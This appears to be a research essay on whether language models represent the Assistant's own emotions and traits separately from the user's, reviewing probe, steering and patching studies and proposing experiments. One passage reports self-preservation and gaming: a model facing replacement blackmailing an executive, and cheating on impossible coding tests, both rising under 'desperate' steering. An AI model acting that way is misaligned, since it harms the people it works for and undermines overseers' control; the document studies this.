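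The probe could also miss a second copy of the Assistant's trait. Only four of the 144 predictions for each prompt concern that trait at the full stops of the Assistant's self-description. If the model had encoded the trait there only along different directions, the current-character slot would have failed and accuracy would have dropped, which did not happen. But if the model had encoded it along both the usual directions and different ones, the current-character slot would still have worked, and using another slot to read the extra copy would have improved the probe's predictions very little in training.

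### The argument against a special self-representation

These results suggest a simple argument:

1. If a model had a special representation of the Assistant's own state, these probes would show directions specific to the Assistant.
2. They show none.
3. So the model has no such representation.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is fairly safe as long as "none" means "none that dominates the shared directions". The first is more doubtful because it assumes that the models studied would have the representation, that it would concern emotions or personality traits, that the texts would activate it, and that the probes could read it.

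The dialogues used to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a weakness of the evidence. They are scripts in which each speaker displays an emotion randomly assigned from a list of 171, including "vengeful", "infatuated" and "sleepy", which Claude does not usually express in its answers. If the model has a representation reserved for its own character, a scripted chatbot displaying one of these emotions might not activate it. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on synthetic texts may partly explain why the vectors seem to apply to all characters equally.

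However, the shared vectors also respond to the Assistant in transcripts the model produced itself. In one coding session, the "desperate" vector becomes active when the Assistant notes that it has used 501,000 tokens and still has work to finish. This vector comes from stories about people with problems such as a bounced rent cheque, so it evidently extends to a problem only an AI would have. This is good evidence that the model uses the shared directions to represent the Assistant's state, but not that it uses only those.

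Linear probes limit this result less than they might appear to, because the team fitted separate vectors for each role. If the model encoded anger differently when the Assistant was angry, the Assistant's vector would differ from the human's. The design could more easily miss a state that the model represents at only a few tokens. If an Assistant-specific direction were as strong as the shared one but active at just one token in fifty, its average over the turn would be 0.02 times as long as $p$. The cosine between the two roles' vectors would then be 0.9998, too close to 1 for anyone to notice the difference, even if that token were the one just before the reply. A direction whose meaning reverses during a conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found for factuality, could also average out. The team also suspects that any lasting emotional state may be implicit in the keys and values of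 earlier tokens, where probes of the residual stream could miss it.

The choice of states may matter even more. Novels and forums are full of emotions and personality traits, so a model already learns good ways to encode them in pretraining and has little need for new ones from post-training. An Assistant also has to track whether a request is permissible, which of several conflicting instructions takes priority and whether the conversation might be a test, which few characters in ordinary text have to do. If post-training creates representations specific to the Assistant, they seem more likely to concern these tasks, and neither study tested for them.

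The evidence also comes from few models. The emotion results are from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the published self-description results are from Qwen3-32B. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Jack Lindsey is an author of both. Models may differ in how closely post-training ties them to the Assistant. In informal trials where open models had to continue the *user's* message, Qwen3-32B wrote plausible user text, while Gemma 4 31B often repeated a single word endlessly or began writing as the Assistant. A model that behaves like Gemma might well represent the Assistant differently internally, too.

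Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They write that they can't rule out Assistant-specific representations that they failed to identify.

How much a negative result should change our minds depends on how likely the experiment was to find the thing if it existed. Let $\pi$ be the probability we gave to a special representation beforehand and $d$ the probability that these probes would have detected it. After a negative result, the probability is

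$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

Suppose the initial probability is 50%. $d$ might be 0.9 for a representation that replaces the shared directions whenever the Assistant is speaking, which would lower the probability to 9%. $d$ might be only 0.2 for a faint additional signal, or for one about something other than emotions and traits, which would lower it to 44%. These values of $d$ are guesses, but they show why the same experiments can be strong evidence against one kind of self-representation and hardly any evidence against another.

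### Which character, and in what state

Other work has found directions that do single out the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* examined Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, they asked 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as its normal self. Another model sorted the answers by how fully they took on the role. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't take on the role and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the rest.

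In all three models, the direction along which these averages differ most runs from figures such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants, reviewers and analysts. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant is only 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine components, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint, so the Assistant is unremarkable in those respects.

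The researchers then defined the axis directly as a difference between averages:

$$v = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar\mu_{\text{roles}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average for the default Assistant and $\bar\mu_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all fully played roles. Steering models away from the Assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities. When Qwen3-32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model from Alibaba, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

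The axis distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. The fixed-role direction that researchers failed to find with emotion probes would instead track the Assistant's state and distinguish an angry Assistant from a calm one. All the measurements behind the axis also come from the model's replies, so they compare different characters speaking in the same position and don't compare the Assistant with the user.

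We can include both kinds of information in the speaker-relative formula by adding a term:

$$h = s\,p + o\,q + c\,v.$$

The new coefficient $c$ measures how much the current character resembles the Assistant. If it doesn't depend on the character's emotion, it cancels when we subtract averages to make an emotion vector, just as a speaker tag does. A model can therefore have a clear direction for *being* the Assistant and still use the same directions for the Assistant's emotions as for anyone else's. Qwen3-32B appears to do the same for traits, because it has both an Assistant Axis and slots that treat the two roles alike.

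In practice, character and state aren't fully independent. When the researchers repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, "calm" was near the Assistant end of the main component, and "bitter" and "mercurial" were near the other end. So $c$ may fall when the Assistant becomes angry. If it falls by $k$, the Assistant's anger vector contains an extra $-k\,v$, which the user's vector may lack because users didn't resemble the Assistant in the first place. A researcher could mistake this extra term for a special representation of the Assistant's anger, when it shows that an angry Assistant is less typical of the character.

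The reverse mistake is also possible. *The Assistant Axis* reports 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed in the Assistant's range while helping with code or writing, but drifted towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The researchers interpret this as drift towards another persona. However, some of the movement could reflect the same Assistant in a more emotional state, and a projection onto $v$ can't separate the two.

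The position on the axis also seems to depend heavily on what the user has just written. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This would resemble the emotion vectors, which also follow the local context. However, the latest message usually resembles the ones before it, so the correlations can't cleanly show whether the model computes its position anew for each reply or carries it forward.

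A more fine-grained analysis of two small models, Gemma-4B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also found signs of the Assistant in the activations. It used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The analysis compared the model as the default Assistant, as four role-play personas and as the writer of a story. Certain features gave other characters the Assistant's traits, or made them describe themselves as an AI, when steering strengthened them. The table shows how often these features were active on average:

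| Model | Default Assistant | Role-play persona | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B-IT | 83% | 51% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 56% | 0.03% |

A pirate the model plays in a chat thus seems to retain something of the Assistant, while a pirate in a story doesn't. One feature in Gemma appears to link the user's "you" to the model's character. When steering suppressed the feature, the model behaved as if the user were talking about someone else.

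These features also concern who is speaking or whom the model is playing, and they may be the closest thing to a self-representation found so far. The model could use a feature that links "you" to the Assistant to work out whose anger a sentence describes, even though the feature doesn't encode whether the Assistant is angry. The emotion itself could still lie along a shared direction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, characters in a story told by the Assistant have almost the same emotion directions as the participants in a chat. In the two small models, however, story characters show hardly any of the Assistant's features.

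### What post-training changed

If post-training builds the Assistant from characters the model already knew, directions like the axis should exist beforehand in some form. *The Assistant Axis* tested this by running role-play answers from Gemma 2 27B through the base model (the version before post-training), and found nearly identical main components. The researchers then used the axes from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models as these completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to come mainly from helpful human professions and to have gained its association with AI later.

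Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model neutral questions and emotionally challenging prompts, and measured the story vectors at the colon before the reply. The two models' emotion scores correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the challenging ones, so the base model's scores account for about 69% and 45% of the variance in the final model's scores, respectively. Post-training kept much of the pattern but changed it considerably on the challenging prompts, where the Assistant's reaction matters most.

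Post-training raised scores for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". For example, when a user asks how the Assistant feels about possibly being retired by Anthropic, the post-trained model shows strong "brooding" activation and much less "cheerful" and "self-confident" activation than the base model. Across the emotions, the changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on challenging prompts, so post-training seems to have made the Assistant more subdued in general.

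The 0.90 may also have a simpler explanation. A constant difference between the two models' activations at the colon would shift each emotion's score by about the same amount on every prompt, even if the difference had nothing to do with emotion. But the replies suggest that at least part of the change is real. When told it is basically perfect, the base model says it is flattered, while the post-trained model says such praise makes it a bit uncomfortable.

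The 0.83 correlation doesn't rule out that post-training created a special representation of the Assistant's state, because the team used the same emotion vectors for both models and didn't look for new ones. The scores are cosines between the activations and these vectors. If post-training had added a component orthogonal to all 171 vectors, the activations would be longer and every score on a given prompt would shrink by the same factor. The relative pattern across emotions on that prompt would stay the same, so a correlation could hardly reveal the addition. The comparison also left out the vectors for the other speaker's emotion, so it doesn't show whether the base model already separates the two speakers in the same way.

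Two other findings from Anthropic show that post-training can favour the Assistant without necessarily giving it separate directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool to translate models' activations into words as the models processed a user's message about taking Tylenol. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the post-trained model's activations yielded words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" when the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safe" when it was 1,000 mg. The base model's activations yielded "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model seems to assess the danger on the Assistant's behalf while still processing the user's sentence. This makes it more plausible that the fear on the user's tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an early form of the Assistant's alarm.

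The other finding is behavioural. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides whether the Assistant's task is a harmless probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the prediction, even though the Assistant can't influence the user's coin toss.

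In both cases, the Assistant's point of view influences how the model processes the user's turn, and there is no sign so far that the user's point of view has a comparable influence on the Assistant's turn. Such an asymmetry would still be compatible with shared directions, because the model could encode "dangerous" the same way whether the judgement is the Assistant's or that of a worried nurse in a novel.

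## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe can read the user's anger from the activations on the tokens of the Assistant's calm reply. But the reply might have been the same if those activations didn't encode the anger, because the model can also attend directly to the user's complaint. A probe only tests whether information is present, so to find out whether the model uses it there, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

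### How information can be present and idle

Suppose that a model writes the user's state $o$ along two orthogonal directions at a token in the reply:

$$h = o\,q_1 + o\,q_2.$$

For a small change $\Delta h$, the score of a possible next word, such as "sorry", changes by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx g \cdot \Delta h,$$

where the gradient $g$ measures how sensitive that score is to each direction. If later layers respond only to $q_2$, then $g \cdot q_1 = 0$. A probe along $q_1$ reads the user's state perfectly, yet adding $q_1$ to the activations leaves "sorry" exactly as likely as before. Probe accuracy can't distinguish the two directions, because both carry the same number.

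Training puts little pressure on a model to remove harmless copies of this kind, since the residual stream has plenty of room for them. A copy that has no effect on the next word may still affect later words, if attention carries it to a later token.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows a gap between what a probe can read and what steering can control in a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. A linear probe separated four emotions in the model's activations, but directions computed by subtracting average activations barely did. For the high-arousal emotions, the directions for two different emotions were almost as similar as one emotion's directions from different speakers. Steering had the effect the label implied only for the emotion whose direction was distinct from the others. The study tested a single compressed model, which had a word error rate of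 24.3% before steering, so other models may behave differently.

Steering and patching also provide slightly different evidence. Steering shows that a direction *can* affect the output, possibly by pushing the activations to values they never normally take. Patching inserts activations that the model computed for another text, but it also carries over everything else that differs between the two texts at that token.

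### Comparing characters and asking about one

Bogdan and Lindsey used both methods to find out what the previous-character slot does in Qwen3-32B. Each of their four experiments had 200 trials, with short lists of six characters. One list begins "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny" and continues with David and Elaine. Alice's trait is readable in the current-character slot on Alice's tokens and in the previous-character slot on Bob's. They wrote the beginning of the Assistant's answer so that the next token had to be a name or a "yes" or "no", and measured how the scores of the possible answers changed.

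In one experiment, the model reads a list in which Bob comes after Alice, and the user asks who came after Alice. In a second list, Alice and Carol trade places, so David comes after Alice. The researchers copied the activations of Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. These sentences have the same words and positions in both lists, so their activations differ only because of the text before them. This shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. Copying the keys had a larger effect than copying the values, which suggests that the model finds the answer by matching a query for "comes after Alice" with a key on the next character's tokens.

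Another experiment asks whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. Here patching would have been misleading. If the researchers had copied Bob's activations from a list where Alice is "uncool", they would also have copied any conclusion that the model had already drawn about a conflict. So they steered instead. From 1,000 lists with random traits, they computed the average activation $v_{\text{prev}}(x)$ at a trait word when the previous character had trait $x$. At the word "cool", they then added

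$$\Delta = 0.1\,\left[v_{\text{prev}}(\text{uncool}) - v_{\text{prev}}(\text{tall})\right].$$

This replaces some of the information that the previous character is tall with information that the character is uncool. Adding the vector to the input of the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to report one. Applying it to the word's keys and values had no such effect. The MLPs at Bob's token therefore seem to combine the two traits there.

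It makes sense that a comparison needs both traits in one place. If $s$ and $o$ are the two characters' traits, each +1 or −1, the traits conflict when the product $s\,o$ is −1, and neither trait alone predicts whether they do. An MLP can compute something like a product from two features of the same vector, and separate slots keep each trait tied to its character.

The steering was delicate. The researchers applied it at every layer, and stronger steering made the model report Bob's own trait as unknown. When they steered Alice's trait on Alice's tokens, both the vector and its negative made "yes" more likely, probably because both disrupted the model. The result for the previous-character slot is more convincing because the vector and its negative had opposite effects.

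The remaining experiments used questions about a single character. In one, the Assistant reasoned about whether the list contained anyone tall. Alice was tall in the source list and funny in the target list. Copying Alice's tokens from the source made the model answer that someone was tall, but copying Bob's tokens, from which a probe could read Alice's height, had virtually no effect.

In the other, the prefilled reasoning ends "The tall character is named". The source list swaps Alice's and Carol's traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the name the model was likely to give, but patching the sentences after them, Bob's and David's, did not.

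The second failure may have occurred because Alice's tokens still carried the information that she was tall, and the model used this original rather than the conflicting copy. That explanation works less well for the question of whether anyone is tall, where one match anywhere in the list should be enough for a "yes". The patching method doesn't explain the failure either, since patching the same kind of tokens did change the answer about who came next. Still, the researchers didn't test whether the model would use the copy if the original were missing. They report in a footnote that steering the previous-character directions also had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

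In Qwen3-32B, then, the same information on the same tokens affects comparisons but not answers to direct questions. If the user's mood works similarly, the model might use the copy on the reply's tokens to choose a tone that suits both participants, but it would answer a question such as "Was I rude just now?" from the user's own words. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that finding a user's opinion on the Assistant's tokens, while the Assistant claims to reason independently, might reveal covert sycophancy, if that opinion affects the reply. The condition is necessary because their results show that information can be present on tokens without affecting the answer.

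### Two bindings on one word

In most texts, each character has some words that apply only to them, so a model can usually do without the previous-character copy. Bogdan and Lindsey constructed sentences where it can't: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The text doesn't say what Alice prepares until "food", where the model has to connect the word with two people and two actions at once.

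The researchers wrote 100 variations and asked about each of the four combinations of person and action, for example by starting the answer with "Bob is the one who prepares". There are two possible objects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model could reach 75% without understanding the sentences, by storing one of the two connections at each object and guessing the other.

Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. When each statement had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can record the food and the action at each person's name. The vocabulary and the facts are the same in all three versions, so the difficulty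 seems to come from connecting two people with one word.

Nobody has established how the successful models do it. They might use a single direction for a whole combination, such as "Alice prepares", or put each person and action in a separate slot. Or they might avoid the problem by storing one connection at "food" and the other at the full stop. The models are closed, so outsiders can't inspect their activations.

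A chat can contain such a sentence, for example "You like and I hate the new design." A model that fails on Alice and Bob might mix up the user's and the Assistant's opinions here, even if probes could read both at the word "design". However, the researchers required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can first split the sentence into "You like the design" and "I hate the design", then use the ordinary mechanism.

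### Steering the Assistant's emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues have much more causal evidence for the Assistant's side of a conversation. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 all 4,032 ordered pairs. For each pair, they compared the scores of answers A and B, then summarised the choices as Elo ratings, as in chess. Being trusted had a rating of 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

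The emotion vectors predicted these preferences. When the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity, activation of the "blissful" vector on the words naming the activity correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and activation of "hostile" at −0.74. To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers steered the model on half of the activities at strength 0.5 and left the rest unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% after steering with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, a vector's effect on the ratings correlated at 0.85 with how well it had predicted them.

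The same experiment includes a case of information that can be read but isn't used. The vectors correlated with the preferences about equally in all the layers tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in those layers read the emotion on the activity's words when the model chooses between the options. The emotion would remain readable in later layers, after those heads have used it.

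It is less clear whose emotion the steering changed. The activities are named in the user's message, and the vector may have made them seem pleasant without changing the Assistant's state. When the team asked the model to describe the activities, steering with "blissful" at strength 0.3 made it call defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, the description no longer made clear what the activity was.

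Steering throughout a task gives better evidence about the Assistant. In one test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of unsteered runs. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of only 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, while steering toward "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with impossible tests, changing the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example of this cheating, the text showed no desperation, so a state can drive behaviour without appearing in what the model writes.

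These vectors also affect what the model says about other people. The team steered the beginnings of two answers, one about how an unspecified man feels and one about how the Assistant feels. In both cases, a vector made the matching emotion word more likely, but the full answers differed more. With the "angry" vector, the model described the man as having clenched fists and bared teeth, but described the Assistant as functioning properly and expressed doubt that it had feelings. The same vector can therefore have different effects depending on whom the sentence is about, as we would expect if the vectors are shared but the model has learned a particular way of talking about the Assistant's feelings.

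Steering seems to work in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in the expected direction in all nine models tested, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3.2 (3 billion). Its table gives changes in activation for the target emotion, which are weaker evidence than changes in a model's choices.

### Changing what the model believes about the user

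Research on how models represent users began with lasting characteristics rather than moods. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. They found that changing these representations changed the model's answers, so the model was using them.

In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Metzgar applied similar methods to the same model to test whether it represents its conversation partner as a human or an AI. The prompts named a partner, such as Gregory (a human) or GPT-4 (an AI). At the token where the model was about to reply, probes identified the kind of partner with an average accuracy of 73.6% across layers and a maximum of 79.5%. In a control where "a human" or "an AI" was only a code word, the average was 51.7%, close to chance. Steering along the probes' directions changed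 13 of 21 measures of the model's language. Steering towards "human" produced more questions, fillers and uses of "like".

This unpublished result shows that information about the other participant can matter at the start of the Assistant's reply. But in one example, steering towards "human" filled the advice about a noisy neighbour with giggles and blushes, so the direction may encode a casual way of talking to humans, along with or instead of the belief that the other participant is human.

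Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to find directions that work for both reading and control. One copy of a model reads a conversation, and a matrix $A$ compresses its activation at the last token into 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. A second copy gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their level of education. Another matrix, $B$, adds those numbers to its activations:

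$$h' = h + Bv.$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gives the answers the model would have given after reading the conversation. The method therefore keeps information that, when written back into the model, affects its answers about the user. The target is the model's belief about the user, which may be wrong.

Holmov and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary steering, which uses averages of the original activations, for 13 characteristics in three models. Probes read the beliefs almost equally well from the original activations and from the 128 numbers. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the new method changed the answer about the user in 78% of cases, ordinary steering in 21%, and a random vector in 13%. All three interventions had the same strength, so the difference came from their directions.

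The method isn't very precise, because editing one characteristic also changed the answers about the other 12 in an average of 37% of cases. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B. A random vector alone changed 27% of the answers in Qwen3-8B.

The study also found that probes trained on prompts that openly stated or strongly hinted at a characteristic had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on prompts of that kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The probes had presumably learned to detect the cues rather than the characteristic itself. In natural conversation, a user's state usually has to be inferred, so testing a probe on explicit statements can greatly overstate how well it works.

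A model's beliefs about the user affect more than its answers to questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues report that changing the intent the model attributes to the user changes whether it refuses the same request. Another 2026 study, *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, found that the position of activations along directions for the user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs predicted which prompts the model refused. Intervening along these directions changed the user profile that the model inferred. The study also found that each kind of information has its own low-dimensional subspace, rather than all of them sharing one general direction.

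To establish that such a subspace consists of the fixed user directions $U$, a researcher would have to show that the same directions don't represent the *Assistant's* knowledge or intent when the Assistant is speaking. These studies show that models use information about users, but they weren't designed to determine how the directions depend on the speaker.

### Beliefs of self and others

Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already looked for separate representations of "self" and "other" by studying beliefs. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Zhu's team showed that linear probes could read the status of a belief from a model's activations, and that manipulating these representations changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks. In a typical task, someone puts milk in the fridge and doesn't see another person move it. The first person still believes the milk is in the fridge, but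 the reader knows it was moved.

"Self" in this setting is the model as a reader who knows the whole story, and "other" is a character who knows only part of it. The Assistant in a chat is also a character, and can be wrong or uninformed. If the user hides a fact in a role-play, the Assistant may have to act as though it didn't know something that the network has just read. The distinction between reader and character may not match the one between Assistant and user at all, since a reader who knows the truth could track the false beliefs of both the Assistant and the user. So a separate representation of the reader's knowledge doesn't establish that the model has fixed directions for the Assistant.

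Later work complicates both halves of the contrast. The lookback experiments in Llama-3-70B-Instruct traced a character's belief to information that the model retrieves only shortly before answering, so an intervention has to target the right layer as well as the right token. Lampinen and colleagues found that even a direction representing what is true can reverse depending on the role the model is playing. A stable representation of the self as an all-knowing reader may therefore be harder to find in a long chat than in a short story.

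### Adding the other speaker's emotion

The most direct causal test of the other-speaker directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in an appendix to the emotion study. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model the greeting "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply for up to 50 tokens. They used two kinds of vector from the Assistant's tokens, one for the Assistant's emotion and one for the human's. If the model uses the second kind to represent the user's mood, adding it should make the Assistant respond as though the user had that emotion. These excerpts show some of the replies:

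| Emotion | With the Assistant's emotion added | With the human's emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | "I don't know what to do." | "You're safe." |
| Nervous | "I don't know if I should say anything." | "Don't worry, I'm here to help." |
| Angry | "wanna know what I'm gonna do?" | "I apologize for the inconvenience." |
| Loving | "I care for you and want to support you." | "I miss her so much." |
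| Calm | "How can you help you with the situation." | "Like, they're just so perfect!" |
| Surprised | "I'm sorry, I'm really confused." | "Welcome to the Luxury Automotive Dealership." |

The replies for fear, nervousness and anger fit the prediction well. The greeting gives no reason for reassurance or an apology, so the vectors must have caused them. The other examples are harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues see compassion in the "loving" reply, but it expresses grief for an unnamed woman and hardly responds to a loving user. The last two replies don't seem to respond to a calm or surprised person at all.

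The team says that "many" of the replies were the expected kind of reaction, but it gives only samples for 12 emotions and no rates. Without ratings by people who didn't know which vector had produced each reply, we can't tell how reliable the effect is.

Even a reliable effect would not show that the model registers the user's anger, because the apology could come entirely from a "sorry" component in the added vector. The vector for an angry human has a cosine of 0.355 with the vector for a sorry Assistant, so at any strength above $0.05/0.355 \approx 0.14$ it adds more than 0.05 of "sorry". In the blackmail test, a strength of 0.05 was enough to change behaviour dramatically. The reassuring reply to fear may likewise come partly from the fear vector's overlap with "valiant" and "vigilant".

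The greeting test also adds an emotion where there was none, so it doesn't show what would happen if researchers removed the other-speaker direction from the reply to an angry user. The Assistant might become less apologetic, or the model might still get the anger from the complaint through attention and leave the reply unchanged. The replies in the table are compatible with either outcome.

If the direction for the other speaker's emotion has no effect in ordinary conversations, the model's activations still fit the speaker-relative formula, but its reply depends on the user's anger only through the user's own tokens. The same would be true if the model separated the two speakers' states only by stage and recalled the user's state by attention. A probe can also read the Assistant's emotion at the user's tokens, but the greeting test used no vectors from those tokens, so it doesn't show whether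 that emotion influences how the model processes what the user says next.

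## Experiments that would tell the arrangements apart

The greeting test does not show how much an ordinary reply depends on the user's mood. More direct experiments would swap the speakers' labels, remove a state, move a state to another turn, block the reply's access to the text that expressed the state, or have one participant speak for or about the other. All five are possible with open models such as Qwen3-32B.

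### Conversations for a fair test

The lines in Sofroniew and colleagues' dialogues can reveal which speaker is the AI. A fairer set would use lines that either speaker could say, for example about a double-booked meeting room, with an angry and a calm version of each. Each version should appear equally often in user and Assistant turns, and the two speakers' moods should be chosen independently. Otherwise, a difference between the roles could reflect only that the Assistant's lines are longer or more polite.

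Turn order is harder to balance because the user normally speaks first and the two then alternate. After a neutral opening message, the Assistant can deliver the first emotional line in half of the dialogues. Alternation also means that the previous turn always belongs to the other participant. If the user sends two messages in a row, the turn before the second message is the user's instead. During that second message, a direction for the other participant should encode the Assistant's mood, while a direction for the previous turn should encode the mood of the user's first message.

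Researchers can control for vocabulary by taking measurements at a sentence that stays the same while the conversation before it changes. For example, "Fine, let's do it your way" is cheerful after a friendly discussion and bitter after a quarrel. Static word vectors give the sentence the same score in both cases, so a probe that separates them must rely on context.

Scripts make this balance possible, but a model may treat a scripted reply differently from one it wrote itself. Researchers should therefore repeat each experiment with replies sampled from the model. Sampling brings back the correlation between the user's mood and the reply, since angry users mostly get apologies. Researchers can hold the user's mood constant by comparing several replies to one message, and hold the reply's words constant by comparing messages that happened to get the same short reply, such as "Done, the file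 is attached."

Running these experiments on both a base model and its chat-trained version would show whether post-training created any difference between the roles. Researchers would have to fit the vectors separately in each version, which Sofroniew and colleagues did not do.

### Exchanging the labels

The researcher runs each dialogue twice. In one run, the angry line about the meeting room has the user's label and the calm answer has the Assistant's. In the other, the researcher swaps the labels but keeps the words and their order the same. One run has to start with the Assistant, which is unusual in a chat, so it is safer to measure only later turns.

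Let $\ell$ be +1 when the present line has the Assistant's label and −1 when it has the user's. As before, $s$ is the speaker's mood and $o$ the silent participant's. We can then write the activation as

$$h = s\,(M + \ell L) + o\,(M' + \ell L') + \ell\, r.$$

$M$ is the effect of the speaker's anger averaged over both labels, and $L$ is how the label changes that effect. $M'$ and $L'$ are the same quantities for the silent participant's mood, and $r$ is a speaker tag. If every combination of moods and labels occurs equally often, simple averages recover each term. For example, $M = \mathbb{E}[s\,h]$ and $L = \mathbb{E}[s\ell\,h]$.

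| Quantity | Fixed-role | Stage-only | Speaker-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ (speaker's mood) | $(A+U)/2$ | $e$ | $p$ |
| $L$ (how the label changes it) | $(A-U)/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $M'$ (silent participant's mood) | $(A+U)/2$ | 0 | $q$ |
| $L'$ (how the label changes it) | $(U-A)/2$ | 0 | 0 |

Fixed roles predict that $L$ and $L'$ are exact opposites, which would be hard to produce by accident. They also predict the length of $L$. If $A$ and $U$ have a cosine of $c$, then

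$$\frac{\lVert L\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{1+c}}.$$

This ratio is 1 for orthogonal directions and still a third when their cosine is 0.8. The test could also detect a modest special representation on top of shared directions. If the Assistant's anger vector had an extra part half as long as the shared one, the ratio would be 0.24. Random error makes $L$ look longer than it is, but a researcher can correct for this by estimating $L$ separately from two halves of the data and taking the dot product of the two estimates, since their errors are unrelated.

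The model's answers are a poor measure here. When asked how the user feels, a model with any of the three arrangements could use attention to recall the text with the user's label, so its answer would follow the labels. Researchers should instead examine the activations token by token, because a recalled mood may appear at only a few tokens.

No published study seems to have tried this exact exchange for moods. Sofroniew and colleagues renamed both speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", which removed the roles instead of exchanging them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* changed the tag around identical text, but it studied the effect on behaviour. Bogdan and Lindsey's turn-taking game between the user and the Assistant comes closest, because both roles drew their descriptions from one pool.

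### Removing a state from the reply

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one injury impairs speaking but not understanding, and another does the reverse. The pattern can't be explained by one ability simply being more fragile than the other. The equivalent here would be finding that removing one subspace impairs only the model's answers about the Assistant's mood, and removing another impairs only its answers about the user's.

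If researchers fitted the subspaces on the reply's tokens, fixed-role and speaker-relative directions would predict the same double dissociation. They should instead fit the subspaces on the user's turn and remove them from the reply:

1. On the user's tokens, fit one subspace for the user's mood and one for the Assistant's.
2. In new conversations, remove one of them from the reply's tokens and from the label before the reply. Do this at every layer from the middle of the network upwards, so that later layers can't easily restore it.
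3. In a further message, ask whether the reply sounded calm or angry, or whether the user was calm or angry, and compare the scores of the two answers.
4. Block the question and answer from attending to the user's original message, so that the model has to get the user's mood from the reply.

If the columns of $B$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, and $\bar h$ is the average activation, the removal is

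$$h' = h - BB^\top(h - \bar h).$$

Under fixed roles, the subspace that holds the user's mood on the user's turn is $U$, which also holds it during the reply, so removing $U$ from the reply impairs answers about the user. Under speaker-relative directions, that subspace is $p$, which holds the *Assistant's* mood during the reply, so removing $p$ from the reply impairs answers about the Assistant.

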